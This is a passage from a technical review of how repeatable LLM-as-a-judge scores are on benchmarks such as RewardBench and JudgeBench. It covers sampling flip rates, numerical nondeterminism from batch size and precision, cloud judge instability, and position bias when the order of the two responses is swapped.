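Yagubyan also simulated majority votes by drawing smaller samples from the 50 trials. A single trial matched the 50-trial verdict 86.6% of the time. Reaching 90% agreement took about three trials, and reaching 95% took 11. Questions with flip rates below 10% needed only three trials to reach 95%, while the rest needed 15 to reach 90%. The binomial distribution predicts this difference for two-way verdicts. A majority of 11 gives the usual verdict 99% of the time if the flip rate is 20%, but only 75%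 of the time if it is 40%.

On the most unstable questions, even the 50-trial verdict is uncertain. A fair coin can give splits as uneven as 32 to 18, and no verdict won more than 32 of the 50 trials on five questions for GPT-4o-mini and six for GPT-4.1-mini. More trials might not settle these questions, because the judge may have no consistent preference.

The 13.6% figure may not carry over to reward benchmarks. It comes from 29 questions and two models from one provider, and Yagubyan deliberately chose pairs of similar quality. The judges gave the two sets of responses average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. Most of RewardBench's Chat pairs differ much more in quality, but JudgeBench's pairs may be closer in quality because both responses come from the same model. Yagubyan also randomised the order of the responses in each trial, so the flip rates include any effect of order. Setting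 the temperature to zero reduced the flip rates but did not eliminate flips.

The figure could also be too low because the main prompt asked for a single label with no reasoning, whereas the judges in this literature write out an analysis first. For ten questions, Yagubyan also tried a prompt that told the judge to think step by step, and it generally produced more flips. The rest of the wording changed too, so reasoning may not be the only cause.

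### From flip rates to benchmark points

Suppose every verdict is either A or B. The decoding part of the score's variance then follows from the items' flip rates $f_i$, and the standard deviation of the score across reruns is

$$SD_{\text{rerun}} = \sqrt{\frac{\text{mean of } f_i(1-f_i)}{n}} \le \sqrt{\frac{\bar f(1-\bar f)}{n}}$$

where $\bar f$ is the mean flip rate. With a mean of 13.6%, this is at most 1.8 points on 350 items and 0.6 points on 3,000. The standard deviation reaches the upper limit only if every item has the same flip rate. Using Yagubyan's individual flip rates gives 1.6 and 0.5 points for both judges. Ties do not raise these figures.

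The numbers are small compared with the flip rate because most flips cancel out. Two runs of such a judge on 350 pairs would give different verdicts on about 63 of them. On average, each run would be right on half of these. The two runs' correct counts would typically differ by about eight pairs (the square root of 63), or 2.3 points. On 3,000 pairs, the typical gap would be 0.8 points.

Yagubyan instead describes the noise as 13.6 incorrect outcomes per run on a 100-question benchmark, and warns that this could reverse rankings when models are up to 10 points apart. That is true of small gaps, but the figure counts every flip, including those that cancel each other out. At this flip rate, a true gap of 10 points on 100 questions would reverse in at most about 2% of reruns, and a gap of three points in up to about 27%.

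Each benchmark's scoring rules change the result somewhat. With a flip rate of 13.6% in every section, the upper limit for RewardBench's headline score is 0.7 points, since its small sections carry extra weight. For a pairwise judge on RM-Bench, the limit is 0.4 points, because the judge's verdict is sampled separately for each of a prompt's nine comparisons, even though the comparisons are not independent items. JudgeBench counts a pair as correct only if the judge is right in both orders (ties aside), so each pair has two chances to flip. If the correct response usually wins in each order and 13.6% of verdicts flip, the upper limit rises from 1.8 to 2.3 points.

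These figures describe reruns on fixed items, and the ordinary standard error of a single run already includes this noise.

### Studies that find stable scores

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reaches a more reassuring conclusion. Its test suite, SAGE, has 650 questions with six answers each, and the judge compares every pair of answers in both orders. SAGE doesn't label any answers as correct. Its first metric is the share of pairs on which the two verdicts contradict each other. The second is the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change for the judge's preferences to form a consistent ranking.

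Feng and colleagues ran two Qwen3 models ten times each. The first metric had a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points for the 4B model and 0.26 for the 30B model. They conclude that the metrics capture a judge's basic reasoning patterns rather than sampling noise. But each run averages over 9,750 pairs of answers. Even if verdicts flipped 13.6% of the time, as in Yagubyan's experiment, the standard deviation would be only about 0.4 points. A stable average on a set this large is therefore weak evidence that individual verdicts are stable.

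Their other evidence is stronger. They had a judge assess 800 pairs 20 times each, and estimated that a new verdict matches the most common one at least 97% of the time. They also found little change in either metric across temperatures. If higher temperatures had made verdicts much more random, contradictions between the two orders should have become more common. When a judge's verdicts barely vary at temperature 1, lowering the temperature can't make them much more consistent.

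The gap between 3% and 13.6% is probably due largely to how close the responses are in quality. SAGE has an easy version, in which six models of varying ability write the responses, and a hard version, in which one model writes all six. Contradictions were about three times as common on the hard version. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most consistent judge, they rose from 7% to 25% of pairs. These figures include order effects as well as decoding noise.

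*ReFigBench* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) offers a direct test of whether noise in individual scores averages out. AI agents were asked to rebuild scientific figures as PowerPoint slides. GPT-5.4 then scored each slide out of 100 three times, covering 1,000 slides from each of ten agent set-ups. Scores for single slides varied by about three points between runs, but no set-up's average moved by more than 0.4 points.

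Independent errors of three points per slide would give an average over 1,000 slides a standard deviation of about 0.1. The averages appear to have varied slightly more than that between runs. Seven of the ten set-ups scored higher in the first run than in their three-run average, and none scored lower, so the judge may have given slightly higher scores throughout that run. A shift that affects every item does not shrink as a benchmark grows, but it cancels in a comparison if it affects both systems equally.

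### Repeated verdicts on JudgeBench

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges from nine providers, including several frontier models from early 2026. For 17 of them, it repeated every judgment three to five times on JudgeBench and on MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 human-labeled comparisons of chatbot answers. It did not repeat the judgments on RewardBench.

On average, 96.9% of verdicts matched the judge's majority verdict on MT-Bench and 95.0% on JudgeBench. The JudgeBench figures ranged from 91.9% for GLM-5 to 98.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These two judges had three runs per item, so their share of minority verdicts is an unbiased estimate of the variance per item. For one presentation order, the standard deviation across reruns is therefore about 1.5 points for GLM-5 and 0.6 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

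All of these runs used temperature 0, with built-in reasoning turned off or minimized where the provider allowed it. The figures therefore probably understate the noise of a judge that samples long analyses. Norman and colleagues cite earlier studies in which over 95% of verdicts stayed the same at temperature 0, but as few as 70% did at temperature 1.

The table converts each study's result into points on benchmarks of two sizes, assuming one verdict per item and equal weights.

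| Study | Repeated judgments | Verdicts against the majority | Rerun standard deviation, 350 items | 3,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yagubyan | 29 close pairs, 50 times each, temperature 1 | 13.6% | 1.6 points | 0.5 points |
| Norman and colleagues | 350 JudgeBench pairs, 3 to 5 times each, temperature 0 | 5.0% | about 1.2 points | about 0.4 points |
| Feng and colleagues | 800 pairs, 20 times each | at most 3% | at most 0.9 points | at most 0.3 points |

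The studies' results agree more than their conclusions suggest. In all of them, most verdicts stay the same across runs, and both Norman et al. and Feng et al. found less consistency on harder material. Decoding noise alone would rarely produce a three-point gap between two runs on a benchmark the size of RewardBench, but gaps of one or two points between runs of the same judge should be common on JudgeBench.

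None of these studies reports how much a sampled judge's overall score varies across repeated runs of RewardBench, RM-Bench or JudgeBench. The conversions above estimate this variation instead, assuming that flips on different items are independent. The *ReFigBench* results suggest that this assumption is only approximately true.

Repeatability is also a poor indicator of accuracy. Qwen 3 8B was among the most repeatable judges on JudgeBench, with 98.7% of its verdicts matching its majority verdict, but it had the lowest accuracy of all 21 judges (64.5%, excluding ties). It also had the strongest preference for one position, which can make a judge more repeatable, since one that always picked the first response would be perfectly repeatable.

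### Voting changes the expected score

Researchers can use repeated runs in two ways. They can score each run separately and average the benchmark scores, which reduces decoding noise without changing the expected score. Or they can combine the judge's outputs on each item before scoring, by majority vote or by averaging its ratings. This also reduces the noise, but it creates a different judge with a different expected score.

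Consider a pairwise judge whose usual verdict is right on 70% of items, with a flip rate of 13.6% on every item. A single run is right with probability 86.4% on those items and 13.6% on the rest, so its expected score is 64.6%. A majority vote over many runs would almost always give the usual verdict and score close to 70%, a gain of more than five points from voting alone. Voting can also lower the score, because it makes the judge wrong more often on items where its usual verdict is wrong.

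The effect is especially large for pointwise judges. Whitehouse and colleagues evaluated their pointwise judges on Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark with about 12,700 pairs that test correctness and 10,200 that record human preferences. They compared greedy decoding, one sampled score per response, and the average of 32 sampled scores.

| Pointwise J1 judge | Greedy | One sample | Average of 32 |
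|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, correctness | 53.8 | 55.8 | 60.7 |
| 8B, human preferences | 54.9 | 55.7 | 60.1 |
| 70B, correctness | 65.0 | 64.9 | 74.8 |
| 70B, human preferences | 50.6 | 50.8 | 65.1 |

Decoding noise can't explain the gains in the last column. Even if every correctness verdict were a coin toss, the score would have a rerun standard deviation of only 0.4 points. Most of the improvement on correctness probably comes from having fewer ties, which count as errors here. With greedy decoding, the 70B judge gave both responses the same score on 13.7% of the correctness pairs, whereas averages of 32 scores rarely tie. Breaking those ties at random would raise accuracy from 65.0 to about 71.9, which is about 70% of the gain from averaging, which reached 74.8. The rest must come from breaking ties better than chance or from correcting errors.

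Greedy decoding can also give systematically different scores from sampling. The 70B judge's correctness score was almost the same with both, but sampling lowered its accuracy on coding problems from 60.7 to 55.7 and raised it on instruction following from 54.6 to 59.7. The score's five parts have about 2,500 pairs on average, so changes of five points are probably too large to be decoding noise. If a baseline uses greedy decoding and a new judge uses sampling, the difference in their scores can therefore come partly from the decoding method.

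Compared with greedy decoding, a majority vote over 32 samples raised the pairwise judges' correctness score from 59.2 to 61.9 for the 8B model and from 72.9 to 73.7 for the 70B model. The 8B model gained 6.6 points on the mathematics part.

A similar gain is possible without extra samples. Wang and colleagues averaged all possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each, instead of taking the most probable one. This raised GPT-4o's RewardBench accuracy from 84.0 to 88.0 when it rated responses from 1 to 9 without reasoning. The most probable scores tied on 17% of pairs, and the weighted average picked the better response in 72% of those. A tie counts as half correct, so breaking the ties adds about 3.7 percentage points, almost the whole gain.

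Single ratings often tie on RewardBench 2. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) picks the response with the strictly highest average rating over one or more calls as the winner, so extra calls can raise the score by breaking ties, even if the individual ratings are no better.

In the results that Whitehouse and colleagues collected on the original RewardBench, DeepSeek-GRM-27B scores 86.0 with a single run and 90.4 when it votes over 32 samples with a second reward model guiding the vote. This 4.4-point difference is larger than most gains reported in papers on new judges. If a new judge votes over 32 samples and the baseline runs once, a gain of one to three points may come from the extra samples alone.

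## Repeated runs without sampling: batch size, numerical precision and cloud serving

A judge can give different verdicts on the same prompt even with greedy decoding, because rounding inside the model depends on things unrelated to the prompt, such as how many other requests the server is handling. This variation is small for some judges, but for others it is about as large as the noise from sampling.

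### Why the same prompt can produce different text

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of an addition can depend on the order of the terms. BF16, a 16-bit format common in language models, has no number between 1 and about 1.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and the total of 1.0043 rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1 after rounding, and adding 0.0027 then gives 1 again. In the 32-bit format FP32, both orders give the same result.

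Most values inside a language model are sums of many products, and a graphics processor (GPU) may split each sum among its cores. The software processes several prompts together in a batch, and the fastest way to split the sums depends on the batch size. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) demonstrates the effect of batch size on matrix multiplication, the main operation in these models. Repeating the same multiplication 1,000 times gave identical results, but computing one row alone gave a different result from computing it in a batch of 2,048. On a shared server, the batch size depends on other users' requests, so the same request can get a different answer a minute later.

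Yuan and colleagues instead attribute the changing order to the scheduling of parallel threads. Thinking Machines Lab disputes this, because the operations a model uses to generate text don't normally depend on which thread finishes first. A small test in *Factorized Context Attention* (2026) fits the batch-size explanation. Repeated runs with eight prompts per batch gave identical scores, but going from one prompt per batch to eight changed five of 225 answers in one set-up and six in another. The number of correct answers never changed by more than three.

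Rounding changes the text only when two candidate tokens are nearly tied, but a long answer has many points where this can happen. Thinking Machines Lab sent a large Qwen3 model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with greedy decoding. The first 102 tokens were always the same, but then 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". The 1,000 runs produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. A change like this in a judge's analysis can alter the verdict, just as a different random draw can, while rounding in a scalar reward model only shifts the score slightly.

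Many large models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a few of many specialised subnetworks, called experts. When two experts score almost equally for a token, rounding can change which one is chosen. In some systems each expert also accepts only a limited number of tokens per batch, so other users' requests can affect which experts process a token. Scale AI, a data and evaluation company, attributes day-to-day changes of 10 to 15% in metrics from its language model judges to expert routing. But it also notes that providers keep changing their models, so some of the variation may come from model updates rather than numerical noise.

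### How much accuracy changes

Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 hardware set-ups that combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 prompts. The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 set-ups, in percentage points. MATH500 has 500 mathematics problems, and AIME'24 has 30 harder ones.

| Model | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 | AIME'24, BF16 | AIME'24, FP32 |
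|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 1.04 | 0.12 | 9.15 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 1.59 | 0.23 | 4.60 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.83 | 0 | 1.71 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.94 | 0.13 | 1.92 | 0 |

The 9.15 is large, but AIME'24 has only 30 problems, and the share of heads in 30 fair coin tosses would vary by about as much. MATH500 is closer in size to JudgeBench. If a judge's verdicts varied as much as the two reasoning models' answers did on MATH500, its score on JudgeBench's 350 pairs would have a standard deviation of 1.2 to 1.9 points. This is similar to the estimates for sampled judges, so greedy decoding in BF16 may not make a judge with long reasoning any more repeatable than sampling does. However, the models were answering mathematics problems, not judging responses, and they could write up to 32,768 tokens, far more than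 the 500 or so of a typical J1 judge.

FP32 removed most of the variation. In BF16, over 90% of the MATH500 answers from the first model in the table differed at some point between set-ups, compared with 2.2% in FP32. But FP32 takes about twice as much memory and time.

Changing the number format also changes outputs. Du and Khan (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, compared BF16 with FP16, another 16-bit format, on the same hardware. Depending on the model and benchmark, 49 to 100% of prompts produced different text. Verdicts change less often than text. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), verdicts on test episodes matched the FP32 verdicts 88.4% of the time in BF16 and 89.6% of the time in FP16. If 11% of a judge's results on JudgeBench changed this way, with gains and losses equally likely, its score would typically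 shift by about 1.8 points. A baseline score copied from another paper may therefore differ from a rerun because of the number format alone.

Rounding also affects sampled judges. A fixed decoding seed repeats the random draws, but a small change in the probabilities can make the same draw select a different token. If every run uses a new seed, rounding should add little variation, because the texts differ anyway. Yuan and colleagues argue that sampling in BF16 needs more runs than sampling in FP32, but their evidence is mixed. On MATH500, with four samples per problem, all four models' scores varied more between set-ups in BF16 than in FP32. On AIME'24, with 64 samples per problem, one reasoning model's scores varied more in FP32.

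### The RewardBench batch-size investigation

Early on, a user of RewardBench's software reported that the scalar model Beaver scored 42.9, 47.6 and 48.0% on UltraFeedback, a set of preference pairs, with batch sizes of 1, 2 and 3. Batch size should not affect the score. The scores themselves are not surprising, because Beaver estimates how harmful a response is and could be expected to score near 50% on general preferences.

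Interconnects published the maintainers' tests on 985 UltraFeedback prompts. The table gives accuracy in percent. "Corrected" means the maintainers had changed how the software truncated and padded the text.

| Model and settings | Batch size 1 | Batch size 5 | Batch size 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A strong, correctly implemented model | 76.4 | 77.1 | 77.6 |
| An older OpenAssistant model | 59.0 | 59.9 | 60.0 |
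| Beaver, right chat template, corrected | 45.2 | 45.6 | 46.1 |
| Beaver, wrong chat template, corrected | 46.6 | 46.7 | 46.5 |
| Beaver, wrong chat template, not corrected | 43.1 | 47.7 | not reported |

The last two rows separate the software faults from the remaining noise. Going from a batch size of 1 to 5 changed Beaver's score by 4.6 points (45 prompts) before the corrections and by only one prompt after them. Batch sizes of 2 and 3 gave slightly higher scores, so the full range after the corrections was 1.4 points.

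The faults came from how the software prepared the text. Such a scalar model computes its score at a special token at the end of the text. When the software truncated a long text, it sometimes cut off that token, and the model then computed its score at the wrong place. The software also pads the shorter texts in a batch with meaningless tokens so that all have equal length. This padding caused a similar problem, and the maintainers moved it from the end of the text to the beginning. The chat template, which marks where the prompt and the response begin, was also wrong in the user's original test.

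The maintainers found a clearer fault in models based on DeBERTa, an older type of language model. They put five copies of the same text into one batch and got scores of −1.98, −2.71, −2.59, −2.74 and −2.57. A properly working model gave all five copies −1.1133. Differences this large point to a bug, which more precise arithmetic would not fix.

The maintainers concluded that an error of 1 to 3% was unavoidable for most accuracy results. Their own figures support the lower end of that range, because scores changed by about one point with the corrected software, and the larger changes came from faults they had found and could fix. A one-point change could still create or hide many of the gains that papers report.

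They also suggested that models with small score margins are more sensitive to noise. The margin is the better response's score minus the worse one's, and a verdict flips when a numerical error pushes the margin across zero. For small errors,

$$\text{share of verdicts that flip} \approx f(0) \times \text{average size of the error in the margin}$$

where $f(0)$ is the density of margins at zero, or roughly how many pairs are close calls. The strong model had an average margin of 2.64. If its margins follow a bell curve, an average error of 0.1 would flip about 0.8% of verdicts, or 8 of the 985. Beaver's average margin was −0.16 with the right template, and the same error would flip about 3%, or 30.

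In the tests, though, the two models' benchmark scores moved by similar amounts, a net 11 prompts for the strong model and 9 for Beaver. Flips in opposite directions cancel, so many more verdicts may have flipped. For the strong model, a net change of 11 would require an average error of at least 0.13. Larger batches also tend to need more padding, so rounding may not be the only cause. The average margin is a rough guide at best, because multiplying all of a model's rewards by ten would multiply its margins by ten without making its verdicts more stable.

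### What has changed in inference software

In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab released batch-invariant kernels, low-level GPU programs that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. But a test with 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26, even with an improved version of the slowest kernel.

SGLang and vLLM, two widely used open-source programs for running language models, have since adopted this approach. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% in SGLang's deterministic mode. In 50 trials that varied how the software grouped the prompts, the normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs for the same prompt, while the deterministic mode always produced one. SGLang also lets users set a seed for each request, which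 makes sampled text repeatable too. At launch, the deterministic mode did not support mixture-of-experts models. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* documentation lists recent NVIDIA GPUs such as the H100 as a requirement.

Researchers who run an open judge on their own hardware can therefore get repeatable scores if they accept the slowdown. Commercial services have less reason to offer this. In an *LLM-42* (2026) test, a single request that needed deterministic output forced its whole batch through the slower kernels and cut throughput by 56%. The paper suggests that this may be why the method is mainly used for debugging and verification. *Vosti* (2026) adds that these kernels alone don't guarantee repeatable results, because the software that schedules requests and reuses earlier computations can also change the output.

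Yuan and colleagues offer another approach, LayerCast, which stores a model's weights in 16 bits but does the arithmetic in FP32. It uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and with it fewer than 3.4% of answers differed between set-ups.

Even so, deterministic software only repeats one of the texts that rounding could have produced. Another type of GPU or a new software version may produce a different one.

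### Judges at temperature zero in the cloud

Researchers who use a commercial judge can't control batch size or number format, so they can only measure the resulting variation. Yagubyan repeated the 29-question experiment at temperature zero, with ten trials per question. The average flip rate fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. GPT-4.1-mini still changed its verdict on seven questions, and its flip rate on one of them was 50%.

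Yagubyan thinks numerical effects in OpenAI's service are the likely cause, but response order could also explain the result, because the temperature-zero test also randomized the order of the two responses. If a perfectly repeatable judge always picked the first response on certain questions, its flip rate on those questions would average 38% over ten random orders. GPT-4.1-mini averaged 33% on its seven unstable questions and had no flips on the other 22. The 7.9% figure is therefore weak evidence of numerical noise.

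*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) avoids this problem by keeping the order fixed. The study used four judges on Google's cloud platform at temperature zero, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the main judge. They judged responses by ten language models on three leaderboards: Arena-Hard (500 prompts), AlpacaEval 2 (805 prompts) and MT-Bench (80 prompts with two turns each). On the first two, the judge compares each response with a fixed reference response. Ayyagari generated the responses once and then ran each judge ten times, so any change in a verdict came from the judge or the service.

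Ayyagari defines the flip rate as the share of pairs of runs that disagree, whereas Yagubyan defines it as the share of verdicts that go against the majority. If there are two possible verdicts and a judge goes against its usual one with probability $f$, two runs disagree with probability $2f(1-f)$. If the disagreement rate is $D$, the standard deviation of a score on $n$ items across reruns is therefore $\sqrt{D/(2n)}$. The last column of the table applies this formula to a benchmark of 350 items with one verdict each.

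| Judge | Runs that disagree, Arena-Hard | Runs that disagree, AlpacaEval 2 | Rerun standard deviation, 350 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% | 0.8 to 0.9 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 0.1 to 0.2 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% | 0.9 to 1.2 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | not completed | 0.7 points |

Most comparisons got the same verdict in every run. Gemini's verdict changed at least once on 12.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons, and on those, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. The other judges had similar rates of disagreement between runs (34 to 40%) on their own unstable comparisons, so the judges differed mainly in how many comparisons were unstable, with Haiku having only about 19 out of 5,000.

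Some of the difference in stability between judges may come from the cloud service. Ayyagari did not prevent the platform from returning stored answers to repeated requests, and stored answers would make a judge look more stable than it is. Gemini also ran with the smallest reasoning budget the platform allowed, and a larger one could make it more or less stable. The experiment can't show which numerical effect caused the flips.

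In a pilot, about 24% of Gemini's verdicts were missing because its output reached the length limit before it gave a verdict. Requiring a fixed output format almost eliminated these failures. As with RewardBench, a fault in the evaluation software could easily have been mistaken for noise in the judge.

### Changed verdicts and changed rankings

Despite these flips, Gemini's rankings on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2 were fairly stable. The same models made up the top one, top three and top five in all ten runs, and no model went from beating the reference to losing to it. Only close neighbours in the ranking changed places. On AlpacaEval 2, Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 3.3 70B had win rates of 39.6% and 39.3%, and their order reversed in four of the ten runs.

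The other judges' rankings changed more. On Arena-Hard, the top three models in Sonnet 4.5's ranking differed between at least half of all pairs of runs. Haiku hardly ever changed a verdict, but its top five still differed between at least 36% of pairs because two models were almost tied for fifth place. Whether noise changes a ranking depends as much on the gap between the models as on the judge's flip rate.

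A ranking that is stable on the same prompts might still change with new ones. To test this, Ayyagari used a bootstrap with 20,000 resamples. For each resample, Ayyagari drew prompts at random with replacement, picked one of the judge's ten runs for each prompt, and ranked the models again. Two neighbouring models counted as indistinguishable if the higher-ranked one stayed ahead in fewer than 95% of resamples. Ayyagari then repeated the analysis with each source of noise alone. The prompt-only version averaged the ten runs and resampled the prompts, while the run-only version kept the prompts fixed and picked one run for each.

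| Leaderboard and judge | Prompt-only | Run-only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Arena-Hard, Haiku 4.5 | 7 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| Arena-Hard, Sonnet 4.5 | 5 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Arena-Hard, Sonnet 4.6 | 7 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| AlpacaEval 2, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 of 9 | 2 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| AlpacaEval 2, Haiku 4.5 | 2 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
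| AlpacaEval 2, Sonnet 4.5 | 4 of 9 | 2 of 9 | 4 of 9 |

With Gemini as the judge, four to six of the nine neighbouring pairs were indistinguishable, and perfectly repeatable verdicts would not have changed these counts. Adding the judge's noise to the noise from the choice of prompts made at most one more pair indistinguishable. One reason is that the variances of independent errors add, so the smaller source barely changes the total error. Another is that the counts change only when a pair crosses the 95% threshold.

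These leaderboards use a judge to rank models that write responses. RewardBench and JudgeBench test the judge itself, and a known correct answer replaces the reference response. The number of indistinguishable neighbours doesn't carry over to these benchmarks, because it depends on how close those ten models were. The flip rates are more relevant because they describe individual verdicts, but they may be higher on JudgeBench, where Norman and colleagues found judges less consistent than on MT-Bench.

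The choice of items probably matters more than reruns on JudgeBench too, at least at temperature zero. Suppose two judges get different results on 24% of its pairs, as Wang's rule predicts for accuracies near 60%, and each judge's results change on 5% of pairs between runs. Rerun noise then accounts for about a fifth (5/24) of the variance in the gap between their scores. If both judges were as unstable as Sonnet 4.5 was on AlpacaEval 2, that share would be about 40%.

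## Order-swap experiments: how the order of the two responses changes the score

Swapping the order of the two responses can reverse a pairwise judge's verdict. Position bias is a tendency to favour a response because of its place in the prompt. Sampling and rounding change verdicts at random, but position bias shifts them in one direction, so averaging repeated runs in the same order doesn't remove it.

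Whether the first or second response is favoured depends on the judge. Most of the judges in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) favoured the first. Padolsey, in *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, found the opposite across eight models, which picked "Response B" about 61% of the time. Small changes to the labels or wording could move that share by 5 to 10 points. In one set-up, telling the models to avoid position bias raised their preference for the second option by over five points. Whitehouse and colleagues put a similar instruction in J1's prompts, but J1's verdicts still depend on the order.

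According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), position bias is strongest when the two responses are close in quality. It should therefore matter more on JudgeBench, where the same model wrote both responses in a pair, than on RewardBench's easy Chat pairs.

### Four ways to handle the order

Suppose a judge never declares a tie and always gives the same verdict for the same order. Let $c$ be the share of items it gets right in both orders, $q_1$ the share it gets right only when the better response comes first, and $q_2$ the share it gets right only when the better response comes second. The share it gets right in exactly one order is then $q = q_1 + q_2$, which *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) calls the conflict rate.

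| Protocol | Score | Score of a judge that tosses a coin |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed order, better response first | $c + q_1$ | 50% |
| Fixed order, better response second | $c + q_2$ | 50% |
| Random order for each item | $c + q/2$ on average | 50% |
| Average of both orders | $c + q/2$ | 50% |
| Position-consistent accuracy | $c$ | 25% |

RewardBench normally randomizes the response order for each item, and so does *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models fit individual users' preferences. *RAG-RewardBench* (2024), a benchmark for answers based on retrieved documents, runs both orders and reports the average. JudgeBench uses position-consistent accuracy, with an extra rule for ties.

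Position-consistent accuracy is always lower than the average of both orders by $q/2$. In an extreme case reported by Tan and colleagues, Mistral-7B, when asked for only a label, picked the first response in 624 of 700 judgments (350 pairs, two orders each) and scored 7.4% on JudgeBench. If the other 76 judgments all went to the second response, its average over both orders was between 47% and 54%, close to chance.

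### How JudgeBench and Goal-Reversed Prompting treat ties

JudgeBench marks a judge correct if it calls a tie in one order and picks the right response in the other, but not if it calls a tie in both. Tan and colleagues argue that a judge that ties twice is either guessing or can't reliably tell the responses apart.

*GRP* (Song, Zheng and Luo, 2025) scores the same pairs more strictly, counting a pair as correct only if the judge is right in both orders. A tie in either order is therefore an error. Its method, Goal-Reversed Prompting, asks the judge which response is worse and infers the better one. The table compares JudgeBench scores for six judges that both papers tested with the usual question of which response is better.

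| Judge | Tan and colleagues | Song and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.3 | 60.0 |
| GPT-4o | 56.6 | 50.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50.0 | 48.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 47.1 | 40.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 39.7 | 23.4 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 33.1 | 16.0 |

All six scores are lower under the strict rule, and Claude 3 Haiku gets only 56 pairs right instead of 116. The tie rule may not explain the whole drop. The prompts that Song and colleagues print offer only two verdicts, while the one used by Tan and colleagues offers five, including a tie. The model versions may also differ.

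Song and colleagues report that reversing the question raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 60.0 to 66.0. Both scores follow the strict rule, so they can be compared fairly. Measured against the original paper's 64.3, the gain would appear to be only 1.7 points. Part of the gain came from fewer contradictions between the two orders, but they don't separate this from better judgment within each order.

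Whitehouse and colleagues also require the right verdict in both orders on JudgeBench. They report 32.3 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 68.9 for DeepSeek-R1, whereas Tan and colleagues report 40.9 and 73.1. The prompts differ here too, so position-consistent accuracies on JudgeBench aren't always comparable across papers.

### J1's scores in each order

Whitehouse and colleagues ran several judges on JudgeBench's 350 pairs in both orders with greedy decoding. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their results.

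| Judge | One order | Other order | Right in both | Average of both orders | Right in exactly one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 67.4 | 42.3 | 32.3 | 54.9 | 45.1 |
| EvalPlanner-Llama-8B | 38.2 | 62.8 | 30.3 | 50.5 | 40.4 |
| J1-Llama-8B | 63.1 | 51.4 | 42.0 | 57.3 | 30.5 |
| J1-Llama-70B | 68.9 | 72.6 | 60.0 | 70.8 | 21.5 |

The choice of protocol changes scores by far more than a typical reported gain. J1-Llama-8B scores 63.1, 51.4, 57.3 or 42.0 under different protocols. Requiring correct verdicts in both orders, rather than averaging the two orders, lowers J1-Llama-70B's score by about 11 points and untrained Llama's by about 23.

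Swapping the order of the responses can also change which judge scores higher. Llama without judge training beats J1-Llama-8B, the same model with that training, by 4.3 points in one order but trails it by 9.1 in the other. EvalPlanner trails Llama by 29 points in one order and leads by 20 in the other, so EvalPlanner and Llama must favor opposite positions.

Gaps this large probably mean that, in a given order, the better response is in the same position in most of JudgeBench's pairs. If it came first in half the pairs, a bias towards either position would help on one half and hurt on the other. That seems to be the case on PPE's 12,700 correctness pairs, where Llama scores 54.7 in one order and 54.1 in the other. But Llama gets only 30.2% of the pairs right in both orders, and another 48.4% right in just one. Similar scores in the two orders therefore don't show that a judge has no position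 bias.

Whitehouse and colleagues also report how often a verdict flips when the order changes, and their figures are slightly lower than those in the last column (27.7% instead of 30.5% for J1-Llama-8B, for example). The difference probably comes from outputs without a usable verdict. If a judge is right in one order and gives no verdict in the other, the pair counts toward the last column even though the verdict didn't flip.

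### Separating bias from noise

A swap also changes the text the judge reads, so a judge with no position bias can still give conflicting verdicts when its preference is weak. If it independently picks a given response with probability $p$ in each order, its two verdicts agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which is at least one half. An unbiased judge should therefore give conflicting verdicts on at most 50% of pairs on average, or 67% if it can also declare ties.

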